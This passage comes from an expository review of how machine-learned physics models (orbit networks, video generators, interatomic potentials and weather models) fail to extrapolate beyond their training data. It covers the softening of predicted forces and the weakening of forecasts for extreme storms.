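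A context of two positions would not work on the original data of Vafa and colleagues, in which the star's mass varies tenfold. Two positions give the planet's velocity but not its acceleration, so a model could not use them to tell a light star from a heavy one. In the simulations of Liu and colleagues, GM is always 1 and planets have no mass, so the force depends only on position. Their result concerns only how the force depends on distance.

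Even three positions would seldom be enough to detect the force after rounding. For the Earth, the term aΔt² over one week is 0.0145 AU, about the width of one bin. At 10 AU from the Sun, the term is a hundredth of a bin. A network trained on weekly positions therefore needs a long context to detect the force on most planets, and a long context favours fitting ellipses.

### Orbits near a black hole

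In general relativity, even a single planet does not follow an exact ellipse, because the point of closest approach shifts with each revolution. For Mercury, the relativistic shift is only 43 arcseconds per century. Near a black hole it can be more than 10 degrees per revolution. Caglar, Kalabalik and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Schwarzschild Geodesic Motion with Lagrangian Neural Networks*, trained a network on such orbits. It outputs a single number, the Lagrangian, from which a standard equation of mechanics gives the accelerations. In units where G, the speed of light and the black hole's mass all equal 1, the correct radial acceleration is

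r″ = −1/r² + (r − 3)ω²

where ω is the angular speed. Newton's version has r in place of r − 3, so relativity changes the second term by a fraction 3/r. The change is 6% at r = 50 and 1% at r = 300, the limits of the training data. At Mercury's distance, where r is about 40 million, it is less than one part in ten million. A network trained on accelerations in the solar system could therefore ignore relativity at almost no cost to its loss, while one trained near a black hole could not.

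The choice of training examples near the black hole also affected accuracy. When Caglar and colleagues picked positions and velocities at random, only 27% of the examples belonged to bound orbits, in which the body lacks the energy to escape. They raised this share to 92% by filtering the examples by energy and including more with low radial speeds. The training loss fell by a larger fraction on the random examples, but the network trained on them gave the least accurate orbits in all eight tests. Fast, unbound motion dominated its average loss, so the loss was a poor measure of accuracy on bound orbits.

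The network trained on the better examples reproduced the shifting orbits and conserved energy and angular momentum to within a few percent. It did less well on time dilation, the difference between the orbiting body's clock and a distant one, when the body was far from the black hole. Caglar and colleagues attribute this to the small share of the loss that comes from distant orbits, where gravity is weak. Their equations support this explanation because, at the same speeds, the acceleration of the time coordinate is about 16 times smaller at r = 240 than at r = 60, so the same percentage error adds only a sixteenth as much to the loss. They did not test the explanation directly by training on distant orbits alone. They expect these orbits to be easier to learn by themselves because the motion is nearly Newtonian, but for the same reason they provide little evidence of the relativistic correction.

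## Video models of moving balls and swinging objects

Unlike the orbit networks, which received the positions of planets as numbers, a video model receives only pixels and has to work out positions and speeds from them. Some developers hope that these models will learn the laws of physics from enough video and then serve as simulators for robots and self-driving cars. Two controlled studies tested this, one with moving balls and the other with lamps hanging from a shaking ceiling, and they reached different conclusions about how well the models handle unfamiliar cases.

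### Balls faster or slower than any in training

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models from scratch so that they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. A two-dimensional simulator produced 32-frame videos, each showing a ball moving sideways at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, or a ball thrown sideways and falling in a curve. The balls had a radius between 0.7 and 1.5 and a speed between 1 and 4, in the simulator's units. They all had the same density, so a ball's mass could be inferred from its size.

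The models were diffusion transformers, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a video remains. They work on a compressed version of the video, which a separate network converts to and from pixels. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out each ball's speed, and generated the rest. The researchers then located the balls in the generated frames and compared their velocities with the simulator's.

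The models had 22.5, 89.5 or 310 million parameters and were trained on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos. More data and larger models both helped on speeds and sizes like those in training. For constant-speed motion, the error fell from 0.022 with the smallest model and dataset to 0.012 with the largest. The simulator's own videos have an error of 0.010 when measured the same way, so there was little left to improve.

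The out-of-distribution tests used new radii (0.3 to 0.6 or 1.5 to 2.0), new speeds (0 to 0.8 or 4.5 to 6.0), or both. On these tests, the largest of these models had an error of 0.427, about 36 times its in-distribution error. More data did not help consistently. The middle-sized model's error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A model with 456 million parameters did no better.

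The failure is surprising because the ball only has to keep its speed. If a ReLU network received the speed as a number and learned to return it unchanged, linear extrapolation would give the right answer at any speed. Speed also varied widely in the training videos, and a wrong speed would have raised the loss considerably. But "keep the same speed" and "move at the nearest speed between 1 and 4" agree on every training video, so the failure is a case of wrong continuation outside that range.

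A model that followed the second rule exactly would have an average error of about 1.0 on unfamiliar speeds if these were spread evenly over the test ranges. Only the radius was unfamiliar in one of the three test conditions, so the overall average would be about 0.7 if the conditions counted equally. The measured error was 0.427, which suggests that the model shifted unfamiliar speeds only part of the way back to the training range.

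Giving the model the initial speeds and sizes as numbers, along with the frames, did not help. In the collision experiments, the numbers slightly increased OOD errors, and a description in words increased them much more. Kang, Yue and colleagues suspect that the extra inputs gave the model more patterns to overfit.

### New combinations of familiar objects

The models did much better when the objects were familiar and only their combination was new. Kang, Yue and colleagues tested this with scenes in which a red ball and four other objects fall and collide. They chose the four from eight types, such as jars, bars and standing sticks, which gives 70 possible combinations. They kept ten combinations for testing and trained a 456-million-parameter model on 6, 30 or 60 of the others, using 100,000 videos per combination. Ten people judged whether the generated videos obeyed the laws of physics.

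| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible, familiar combinations | Implausible, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600,000 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

The number of videos rose along with the number of combinations, so the experiment does not fully separate variety from quantity. Variety is the more likely explanation, because 600,000 videos were already enough for familiar combinations. Model size mattered too. A model with 89.5 million parameters, trained on all 60 combinations, produced implausible videos for 24% of the new combinations.

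A smaller experiment shows how such combining can fail. A model learned collisions from one set of videos and bounces off a wall from another set, which contained no red ball. When a test required a collision followed by a bounce, the red ball sometimes vanished after the collision.

### Imitating the nearest training case

Kang, Yue and colleagues tested how the models handled unfamiliar speeds by removing a range of speeds from the middle of the training data. When only speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0 were left, a ball that started at a speed between them tended to speed up or slow down towards one of these ranges. When the gap was narrower, the model usually kept the correct speed. In the collision videos, errors were small for pairs of speeds surrounded by training examples and large for pairs outside them.

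Another experiment used training speeds of 2.5 to 4.0 and test speeds of 1.0 to 2.5. A model trained only on balls moving from left to right made the slow balls move too fast. A second model, trained on both the original and mirrored videos, sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction right after the input frames. The researchers conclude that the models imitate the most similar training case instead of applying a general rule.

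These reversals fit strict imitation of the nearest case less well than a looser matching in which the model sometimes picks a less similar case. A ball moving right at a speed of 1.0 differs by 1.5 from the slowest rightward ball in training and by 3.5 from the slowest leftward one, so strict imitation would keep it moving right. The main experiments also seem to have used mirrored videos, so reversals may account for some of their error.

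*PhysWeep* (2026) proposes a more direct test of imitation. The test prompts a video generator for motion with a particular value of a physical parameter, then measures that parameter in the resulting video. For unusual requests, it checks how well the results fit the rule that the generator returns the value at the edge of the familiar range.

### Colour before shape

Kang, Yue and colleagues also tested which features matter most when a model matches a new video to its training data. They trained a model on red balls and blue squares, then gave it the first frames of a video of a blue ball. In the frames the model generated, the ball immediately became a blue square. A red square likewise became a red ball, and this happened in all 1,400 tests. From similar comparisons of other pairs of features, the researchers derived the order colour, size, velocity, shape. When a combination of two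 features is new, the model keeps the one earlier in this order and changes the other to match the training data.

The evidence is strongest for the two ends of this order. Colour never changed in these comparisons, and the model changed shape to preserve each of the other three features. When the researchers compared size and velocity over a continuous range of values, the model usually preserved both and slightly favoured size only at the extremes. It also usually combined colour and size correctly. The order held for the three pairs that the researchers retested with a different network for compressing the videos.

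In the training videos, colour and shape always went together, as location and shape did for the stars and moons. The data therefore favoured neither, so the model's reliance on colour over shape must come from its inductive bias.

The researchers suggest that the order depends on how much each feature changes the pixels. If a square is just large enough to contain a ball, the two differ only at the corners, an area about 27% of the ball's. Changing the colour affects every pixel of the ball, so a blue ball is closer, pixel by pixel, to a blue square than to a red ball. Simplicity bias offers another explanation, because one pixel inside the object is enough to tell red from blue, while telling a ball from a square requires information about the object's outline.

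To test their explanation, the researchers replaced the square with a ring, which differs from a ball of the same colour by many pixels. The model no longer consistently preserved colour over shape. A red ring sometimes became a red ball and sometimes a blue ring. This supports the pixel explanation, since colour was as simple a feature as before. However, simplicity bias could also explain the result, because a ring's empty centre makes it easier than a square to distinguish from a ball.

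The two explanations also overlap. Hermann and colleagues found that networks rely more on features with a larger scale, and a feature that changes more pixels has a larger scale in the input. Training on two similar shades of red would separate the explanations better. One pixel would still identify the shade, but changing the shade would alter the pixel values very little. If shape then took priority over colour, the size of the pixel change would be the better explanation.

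### A lamp in an earthquake

These results might suggest that video models lose any rule that the common training cases do not require. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, found a clear exception. They trained video models on a lamp that hangs from a ceiling during an earthquake. The lamp's angle θ follows

θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″/L) cos θ,

where u is the horizontal position of the ceiling, L is the effective length of the pendulum, ω² = g/L, and ζ = 0.005 sets the damping. This is the earlier pendulum equation with damping and shaking added.

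The researchers adapted six existing video models by freezing their original weights and training small additions. The training set had 5,206 simulated 12-second videos, with eight lamp shapes and five lamp lengths from 0.81 to 1.51 metres. Each model received the first frame, the ceiling's motion and two numbers describing the lamp's length. It then generated two seconds of video at a time, starting each segment from the last two seconds it had generated. The loss measured errors in the compressed video and contained no term for the laws of physics.

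Most of the motion in these videos is a small swing. The researchers calculated how much two other effects contribute over two seconds, as a share of the swing's squared displacement, and tested which models reproduced each effect.

| Effect | Share of squared displacement | Models that reproduced it |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp swings most when the shaking matches its natural frequency | main part of the motion | 6 of 6 |
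| The lamp rises at both ends of its swing, along an arc | 5.8% | 5 of 6 |
| Larger swings take longer | 0.74% | 5 of 6, after seeing two seconds of motion |

The last effect is the dependence of the pendulum's period on amplitude. The researchers released the lamp at angles of up to 60 degrees with no shaking. The true period is 7.1% longer at 60 degrees than at 10. They scored each model by the fraction of the true increase it reproduced, so a model that ignored amplitude would score 0 and a perfect one would score 1. When first given two seconds of a real swing, five of the six models had median scores between 0.60 and 1.32 at the larger angles.

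The models could have copied the period from those two seconds. To check, the researchers replaced those seconds with an artificial swing that ended in the same position but whose period did not depend on amplitude. The scores fell by only 0.02 to 0.20, so the models mostly computed the period themselves.

When given a single starting frame, only one model, Wan, reproduced the effect, in three of four sets of runs. Hunyuan left the lamp motionless at 60 degrees every time, but swung it with nearly the right period when given two seconds of motion. The training videos always began with the lamp at rest, so a lamp held at 60 degrees was an unfamiliar first frame. A test using only single frames would have wrongly suggested that Hunyuan had not learned the effect.

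### What the lamp models generalised to

The adapted models also handled many new conditions. Wan's average horizontal error was 18.7 millimetres, less than one pixel, on 400 test videos with new earthquakes, buildings, lengths or hanging objects. When two or three objects of different lengths hung from the same ceiling, each swung with its own period, although the training videos had shown only one object. Wan also made a lamp in a real photograph swing with the correct timing.

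The results for new lengths show that video models do not always imitate the nearest training case. For lamps of 0.70 and 1.76 metres, the researchers calculated which length would produce the motion in each generated video. Wan's median error was at most 6.3%, while the nearest training lengths were 14% to 17% away. For three of the six models, the calculated length was outside the training range on the correct side in every test.

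Every training video had placed the lamp at the centre of the picture. When the researchers moved it 750 millimetres away, four of the six models shifted it back towards the centre by between 75 and 288 millimetres. The researchers also trained Wan to generate videos of a block rocking on a shaking floor. The block should lose some of its rotational speed each time it hits the floor, but the drop in the generated videos was only 31% of the true one, even though the compressed training videos preserved it. Li and colleagues suggest that impacts are harder to learn than amplitude because they are brief, while amplitude affects every swing.

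Two more models, trained from scratch on the same lamp videos, help to separate the effect of those videos from that of Wan's earlier training. Both learned that larger swings take longer, and their error on ordinary validation videos was about half of Wan's. But the lengths calculated from their videos were outside the training range in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for Wan. When three objects hung from the ceiling, both models merged them into one at the centre. The lamp videos were therefore enough to teach the weak effect of swing size, but generalising to new lengths and scenes seems to have depended on the earlier training.

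Earlier training does not always help. Kang, Yue and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Video Diffusion, an existing video model, on their constant-speed videos. Its error was 0.051 in distribution and 0.908 out of distribution, compared with 0.014 and 0.358 for a model trained from scratch. They attribute the higher errors to the large difference between internet videos and their simple scenes. The lamp study used newer models and left their original weights unchanged, which may have preserved more of what they had learned. It also tested lengths only slightly outside the training range, whereas the fastest test balls moved 50% faster than any in training.

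### Why the models learned such a weak effect

The effect of amplitude was easier to detect than its average share of 0.74% suggests, because most of it comes from the 1.0% of two-second windows in which the lamp swings beyond 45 degrees. If each training video contains six two-second windows, about 300 windows include swings this wide. The effect is large in these windows. For a one-metre pendulum released from 60 degrees, ignoring it would misplace the lamp by about 30 centimetres, or roughly 15 pixels, within two seconds.

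The training videos also came from an exact simulation, so the lamp videos had none of the measurement noise that nearly hid the effect of amplitude in the earlier pendulum example. A model that had learned the main swing could therefore still reduce its loss by learning how amplitude affects the period. No easier feature predicted the longer period, so the model had no shortcut to learn in place of amplitude.

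The study therefore counts against the claim that networks always ignore effects that contribute little to the loss. Networks can learn such effects when the data are clean, the rare examples are clear and no shortcut predicts the same thing. The poor results for impacts suggest that a small contribution to the loss can still be a problem. The study does not show that the models would have extended the effect to large swings without any in the training data. Repeating the test with models trained without windows beyond 45 degrees would show whether they continue the curve correctly.

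Changing the model's design may also improve extrapolation. *Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) describes a model that reasons about motion in a compressed representation of the video and claims this is the first video world model to extrapolate learned motion beyond its training distribution.

### How current video models score on physics tests

Large commercial and open video models still make many physical errors. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 40 tasks by measuring quantities such as periods, angles and water levels in the generated videos. The best model, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5, scored 57.8 out of 100. All eight scored above 93 on water levels in connected vessels. On free fall, where the distance should grow with the square of the time, they averaged 26.6, even though every video passed a check for visual consistency.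 Scores for a pendulum with large swings ranged from 44 to 80.

Other tests also find that generated videos can look realistic and still get the physics wrong. In *Principia* (2026), six video generators scored around 0.8 for visual quality but below 0.5 for physics. *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) scores OpenAI's Sora 2 at 0.95 for showing the right objects and 0.69 for physics, and Google's Veo 3 at 0.98 and 0.68. *RigidBench* (2026) compares generated videos with reference videos and finds that the models whose frames best match the references are not the ones whose objects move most accurately.

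Many errors occur when a model has to carry an object's position and speed forward in time. *Apple-π* (2026) reports that video models do worse when one physical process sets the starting conditions for another. *Motion Without State* (2026) finds that nine models produce motion that looks right locally but does not correspond to a consistent physical state. This resembles the lamp study, in which most models needed to see some motion before they could continue it correctly.

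The scores also depend on how the tests are run. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) corrected a widely used benchmark that compares generated videos with recordings of real experiments. With improved prompts, six models scored between 25 and 35, on a scale where 100 means that a generated video matches the recording as closely as a second take of the same experiment does. With the original prompts, Sora 2 scored 40.6 in a single run in October 2025 but averaged 15.7 in April 2026. The improved prompts raised the April score to 26.5, partly by reducing unwanted camera movement.

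These benchmarks cannot show which cause produced an error. As Kang, Yue and colleagues point out, outsiders do not know how many videos of physical experiments the training data contain. A model that gets free fall wrong may have been trained on few clear examples of it, or on many and learned an easier pattern instead.

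## Interatomic potentials trained near equilibrium

A machine-learned interatomic potential is a network that predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each one. Several widely used potentials were trained mostly on crystals with atoms near their resting positions, and they predicted forces that were too weak when atoms were further from those positions. The main databases for simulating atoms are public, which makes it easier to trace a model's errors to its training data.

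### From quantum calculations to an energy surface

To simulate a material, researchers calculate the force on every atom, move the atoms a tiny step and repeat. Accurate forces usually come from density functional theory (DFT), a quantum-mechanical method that calculates how the electrons are distributed around the nuclei and the energy of the arrangement. DFT is too slow for large or long simulations, but a potential trained on DFT results can give similar answers with a small fraction of the computation.

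The network computes an energy for each atom from the types and positions of its neighbours, then adds these up:

E = E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ

The force on an atom is minus the derivative of E with respect to its position. The energies of all possible arrangements of the atoms form the potential energy surface. Stable crystals lie at the bottom of valleys in this surface, its slopes correspond to forces, and the curvature of a valley determines how fast the atoms vibrate.

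Much of the training data comes from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated crystal properties. To find a stable structure, its software starts from a plausible arrangement of atoms and moves them to lower the energy until the forces almost vanish. Each step of this relaxation gives an energy and a set of forces. One collection of these steps, MPtrj, contains 1.58 million structures. Because a relaxation usually starts near an energy minimum and always moves towards it, the data contain little about higher-energy structures around the minimum or the barriers between minima.

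Symmetry narrows the data further. In rock salt, every ion sits at the centre of a symmetric arrangement, so the forces from its neighbours cancel. Relaxation can change the spacing of the ions but never moves one off centre. The records for rock salt therefore contain no direct information about the force that would pull a displaced ion back, and a network has to infer it from less symmetric compounds.

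### Forces that are too weak

*Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (Deng, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tests three potentials that cover most of the periodic table: M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0. Away from equilibrium, all three tended to underpredict energies and forces, an error the researchers call softening. They measure it with the softening scale, which is the slope of a straight line fitted to predicted forces plotted against DFT forces. A slope of 1 means no systematic error, and a slope of 0.8 means the predicted forces are typically 80% of the DFT forces.

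For the main test, the researchers chose 1,000 compounds from WBM, a collection of crystals made by swapping elements in Materials Project structures. None of these crystals was in the training data. They simulated each compound at 1,000 K, took ten high-energy arrangements from the simulation and compared the predicted forces with DFT. With each of the three potentials, the softening scale was below 1 for more than 90% of the compounds.

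CHGNet's softening scale was 0.859 for Li₂B₃PO₈, a lithium compound examined in more detail. The table gives mean absolute errors for this compound and for a separate test on moving magnesium ions.

| | M3GNet | CHGNet | MACE-MP-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.23 million | 0.41 million | 4.69 million |
| Training structures | 0.19 million | 1.58 million | 1.58 million |
| Force error, Li₂B₃PO₈ (eV/Å) | 0.220 | 0.190 | 0.176 |
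| Force error after rescaling (eV/Å) | 0.184 | 0.162 | 0.155 |
| Error in magnesium migration barriers (eV) | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.30 |

*Computational Analysis of the Energetic Stability of High-Entropy Structures* reports much smaller force errors for M3GNet and CHGNet on their own training data: 0.072 and 0.077 eV/Å, respectively. The electronvolt (eV) is a unit of energy, and an ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre.

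A network can have a slope below 1 without being biased. If it minimises squared error but cannot predict the forces exactly, its predictions vary less than the true values, so the slope is below 1 even on familiar data. Scaling up those predictions would make them worse. Here, multiplying all the predicted forces by a single number reduced the average error by 12% to 16%, so the predictions were too weak.

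The same bias affected many other quantities. The potentials underestimated most of the energies needed to create 147 surfaces and about 130 point defects, such as missing atoms. They also underestimated the energy cost of mixing magnesium oxide with calcium oxide, which would make the two appear to mix at too low a temperature. The highest predicted vibration frequency was too low in more than 90% of 229 materials, and so were most of the energy barriers on 470 migration paths for magnesium ions.

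### Effects on vibrations and hopping rates

Near an energy minimum, the energy is about ½kx², where x is an atom's displacement and k is the stiffness. The force is then −kx, and an atom of mass m vibrates with frequency √(k/m)/(2π). A softening scale of 0.8 reduces k by 20%, so the frequency falls by about 11% (√0.8 ≈ 0.894).

Errors in migration barriers matter more. An ion in a battery material moves by hopping from one site to another, and the barrier is the energy it needs to get over the pass between them. The hopping rate is approximately

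rate = ν exp(−barrier/k_BT),

where ν is the number of attempts per second, k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 300 K, k_BT is 0.0259 eV. If the true barrier is 0.5 eV and the potential underpredicts it by 20%, the predicted barrier is 0.4 eV and the rate is too high by a factor of

exp(0.1/0.0259) ≈ 48.

If ν also falls by 11% because the atoms vibrate more slowly, the predicted rate is still about 43 times too high. At 1,000 K, the same barrier error makes the rate only about three times too high, so a check at high temperature could miss most of the problem. If a barrier is too low by 0.30 eV, which is MACE-MP-0's average barrier error, the predicted rate at 300 K is about 100,000 times too high.

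Potentials can overestimate energy barriers as well as underestimate them. *Bridging Atomistic and Mesoscale Lithium Transport via Machine-Learned Force Fields* (2025) reports that a pretrained MACE potential predicted barriers up to 15% too high or too low for lithium in two silicon compounds. Fine-tuning reduced the errors to between 2% and 5%.

### Why the surface is too soft

Deng and colleagues attribute softening to the lack of high-energy arrangements in the training data. In the abstract of the published version, *Systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials*, they slightly more cautiously attribute it "primarily" to underpredicted curvature, which results from this sampling. For migration barriers, the error is largely one of extrapolation, since the saddle point is usually far from any arrangement in a relaxation trajectory.

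Errors in vibration frequencies need a further explanation because these frequencies depend on the energy surface very close to the minimum. A typical calculation moves an atom by 0.01 Å and computes the force that pulls it back. If the stiffness is 5 eV/Å², that force is 0.05 eV/Å, which is less than CHGNet's average error on its own training data. A network can therefore get the curvature wrong with little effect on its loss, even where it has plenty of examples. In very symmetric crystals, the relaxation contains no such displacements.

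Softening also depends on the choice of network. MACE-MP-0 showed less softening than CHGNet, although both were trained on MPtrj. MACE-MP-0 has about 11 times as many parameters and a different design, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of size and design.

*Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials are Ready for Phonons* (Loew, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared potentials with about 10,000 DFT calculations of vibrations. Some potentials were very accurate, but others made large errors even though they predicted energies and forces near equilibrium very well. A potential can therefore have a low error on relaxation data and still get the curvature of the energy surface wrong.

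### Repair by fine-tuning

Because much of the softening is a constant factor, a small amount of data can correct it. Deng and colleagues froze CHGNet and added one adjustable number that multiplied its energy, and therefore all its forces. They fitted this number to a single high-energy arrangement of Li₂B₃PO₈. The softening scale rose from 0.859 to 0.965, and the force error fell from 0.190 to 0.166 eV/Å. Fine-tuning all of CHGNet's parameters on ten arrangements reduced the force error to 0.125 eV/Å.

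Across the 1,000 compounds, the best single multiplier for each would remove only about 15% of the force error. The multiplier also rescales total energies, including those that were already right, so it suits simulations of one compound better than comparisons between compounds. It cannot correct barriers that are too high in some places and too low in others, as in the silicon compounds.

The source of the new arrangements also matters. In *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and Its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, researchers adapted a MACE potential to a liquid containing citric acid and dissolved metal ions. The universal potential they used to generate training arrangements made the bonds between oxygen and hydrogen too flexible. A model fine-tuned only on these arrangements produced chemical reactions that do not occur, because its simulations reached arrangements that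 the universal potential had not generated. The researchers found that they had to alternate between running simulations and collecting new data.

### Off-equilibrium data on a large scale

*Open Materials 2024 (OMat24) Inorganic Materials Dataset and Models* (Barroso-Luque, Shuaibi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta dataset that supplies off-equilibrium data for a wide range of materials. It contains 118 million structures with DFT energies and forces. The team started from relaxed crystals and disturbed them in three ways. They displaced atoms at random, typically by a few tenths of an ångström, and stretched or squeezed the crystal. They ran short DFT simulations at 1,000 K and 3,000 K. They also displaced the atoms in some crystals and let them relax again.

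The team tested for softening in energies, forces and vibration frequencies. Networks trained first on OMat24 and then on relaxation data had much less energy and force softening than networks trained on MPtrj alone. The softening nearly disappeared in two designs, eSEN and EquiformerV2. A MACE potential trained on MPtrj and about 10 million further relaxation structures also improved, but not as much. This suggests that the kind of data matters, although OMat24 is also much larger.

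Fine-tuning on relaxation data, the second stage of training, brought back some softening. An eSEN model trained only on OMat24 showed no softening in its vibration frequencies, but after fine-tuning, its frequencies were softer than those of an eSEN model trained on MPtrj alone. In every model design the team compared, the versions trained only on OMat24 had less softening of all three kinds than the fine-tuned versions.

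Developers fine-tune these models because OMat24's DFT settings differ slightly from those of Matbench Discovery, a leaderboard that tests whether potentials can identify stable crystals. The fine-tuned eSEN model set a new record there, even though fine-tuning had made its curvature less accurate. Matbench Discovery also tests thermal conductivity, which depends on curvature, but its main stability scores are for relaxed crystals.

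Fine-tuning on relaxation data does not always make predicted vibrations less accurate. In *A Comprehensive Assessment and Benchmark Study of Large Atomistic Foundation Models*, Anam, Aghoghovbia and colleagues (2025) found that an EquiformerV2 model pretrained on OMat24 predicted forces well, but its fine-tuned version predicted thermal conductivity and other vibrational properties more accurately than any of their other models. Their overall accuracy scores also reflect errors other than softening, so a model can score better and still be slightly too soft.

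### Crystal symmetry as a rival explanation

In *Energy Underprediction from Symmetry in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Nong, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem lies in how networks handle crystal symmetry. They tested nine potentials on about 150,000 Materials Project crystals, 93% of which were in MPtrj. They used each potential to relax the crystals again, starting from the DFT-relaxed structures. The potentials underestimated many of the energies, which made those crystals look too stable.

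The errors were largest in crystals whose symmetry left the atoms most free to move. For ORB-MPtrj, the most accurate of the nine, the average error in a measure of stability rose from 12 to 41 meV per atom in the less symmetric crystals, but only from 11 to 14 in the more symmetric ones. Nong and colleagues suggest building symmetry into the networks. They also say their results might refute the sampling explanation, because a model trained on OMat24 still underestimated some energies.

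The pattern has a simpler explanation. A relaxation moves the atoms to lower the predicted energy, so if it starts from the true minimum, any error in the forces can only lower the prediction. Even purely random errors would have this effect, and it would be largest where the atoms are free to move. The correlation with symmetry therefore doesn't show that the networks' design is at fault.

Nong and colleagues also fine-tuned CHGNet on the less symmetric crystals, without success. But these data also came from relaxations, so the experiment did not test whether off-equilibrium data would help. Their evidence from OMat24 is also hard to interpret, because that dataset's DFT settings differ from those used for the reference energies. Still, the study shows that potentials can make substantial errors even on crystals from their own training data once the atoms can move.

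### Two incompatible sets of reference energies

Inconsistent DFT calculations cause a separate problem. Standard DFT is inaccurate for some metal oxides, so the Materials Project adds an energy term, the Hubbard U correction, for eight metals, including iron, nickel and chromium. It applies this term only when oxygen or fluorine is present. In *Better without U*, Warford, Thiemann and Csányi (2026) compared 25,094 structures calculated with and without the correction and found that it raised the energy by an average of 0.46 eV per atom.

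A potential trained on both kinds of calculation has to join two incompatible energy surfaces. When an oxygen atom approaches a pure metal, the predicted energy rises towards the higher surface, as if the metal repelled the oxygen. MACE-OMAT-0, trained on OMat24, predicted that oxygen would not bind to any of the eight metals. MACE-MP-0b3, trained on the much smaller MPtrj, predicted binding on all eight, though too weakly and usually with a false energy barrier. Warford and colleagues link the difference to the many OMat24 structures that contain only a little oxygen. A network trained on these structures learns to predict a jump in energy as soon as an oxygen atom comes within range.

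The false repulsion comes from a fault in the training labels, and more data with the same fault can make it worse. That fault does not explain softening in general. Deng and colleagues excluded materials with the Hubbard correction from their vibration test, yet the predictions were still too soft for more than 90% of the remaining materials. OMat24 also affected the two problems differently, reducing softening but making the false repulsion worse.

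A mismatch between the reference calculations and the training data can distort tests of migration barriers. In a lithium benchmark used by *Atoms that Matter* (2026), the reference calculations omit the Hubbard correction, while the potentials were trained on data that include it. Of the 1,656 hops tested, 1,035 involve a crystal with an element that can receive the correction, so the researchers report these hops separately.

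Warford and colleagues recommend leaving the correction out of future datasets. For existing ones, they subtract a fixed energy for each affected metal atom, which reduces the average gap between the two surfaces to 0.014 eV per atom. Fine-tuning MACE-OMAT-0 on MatPES, a dataset without the correction, also removed the false repulsion.

### Tests against measured minerals

DFT is an approximation, so a potential could match it perfectly and still disagree with experiment. In *UniFFBench*, Mannan, Bihani and colleagues (2025) tested potentials on about 1,500 minerals with measured structures. They ran simulations at the temperatures and pressures of the measurements and counted a run as failed if it broke down or gave an error above 100%. CHGNet and M3GNet failed on more than 85% of the minerals. The researchers attribute these failures to jagged forces between atoms that come very close together,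 a different fault from softening.

Newer potentials were much more stable but still inaccurate. UMA, trained on about 500 million structures including OMat24, and MACE-OMAT both completed all their simulations. Their average density errors were 5.3% and 6.9%, while practical use requires 2% to 3%. Part of this gap comes from DFT itself, whose density errors on ten minerals averaged 2.5%, compared with 5.2% for the potentials.

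Elastic constants, which measure how strongly a crystal resists being stretched or sheared, depend on the curvature of the energy surface. UMA and MACE-OMAT had errors of about 20% to 45% in the individual constants. ORB completed every simulation, but its errors exceeded 80%. It predicts forces directly instead of deriving them from an energy, so its forces need not correspond to any energy surface.

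These elastic errors are an unreliable measure of softening. The averages don't distinguish predictions that were too high from those that were too low. The calculations also stretched each crystal by at most one part in 10,000 and stopped relaxing its atoms once every force was below 0.05 eV/Å. For a 2 Å bond with a stiffness of 5 eV/Å², that stretch changes the forces by about 0.001 eV/Å. The atoms in many crystals may therefore not have relaxed at all, which would make the calculated elastic constants too large even for a perfect potential.

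Neutron scattering tests the curvature of the energy surface more directly because it measures vibration frequencies. Armstrong, Jackson and Elena (2026), in *High-Pressure Inelastic Neutron Spectroscopy*, compared simulated spectra with measurements at different pressures. Pressure pushes the atoms closer together, so the comparison tests the surface at more than one atomic spacing. They report this as the first demonstration with neutron spectroscopy that a machine-learned potential can transfer between physical conditions.

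## Weather models and storms stronger than any in their training data

AI weather models learn from records of past weather. On ordinary days they forecast about as well as the best physics-based models, or better, but their forecasts of events more extreme than any in those records have often been too mild. Forecasters cannot add stronger storms to the records until they happen, whereas developers of interatomic potentials could calculate the high-energy arrangements missing from their databases.

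### Forty years of reconstructed weather

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations for its motion and heat in small time steps. An AI model replaces the equations with a network f that takes the whole state of the atmosphere, x, and predicts the state some hours later:

x(t + Δt) = f(x(t))

The time step Δt is usually 6 to 24 hours, and the model makes longer forecasts by using each prediction as the next input. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the leading models as all working in broadly this way. They learn from about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The usual source is ERA5, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5's grid points are 0.25 degrees apart, or about 28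 km at the equator.

One ERA5 snapshot every six hours from 1979 to 2015 makes about 54,000 training examples. In 5% of them, the lowest sea-level pressure in the tropics is below 970 hectopascals (hPa), a level that only the strongest tropical cyclones reach in ERA5. Normal pressure is about 1,013 hPa, and lower pressure means a stronger storm. The inner 200 km of a cyclone covers only 0.025% of the Earth's surface, so errors there add little to a loss averaged over the globe. Some possible storms, which climate scientists call gray swans, are not in the record.

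### FourCastNet without strong cyclones

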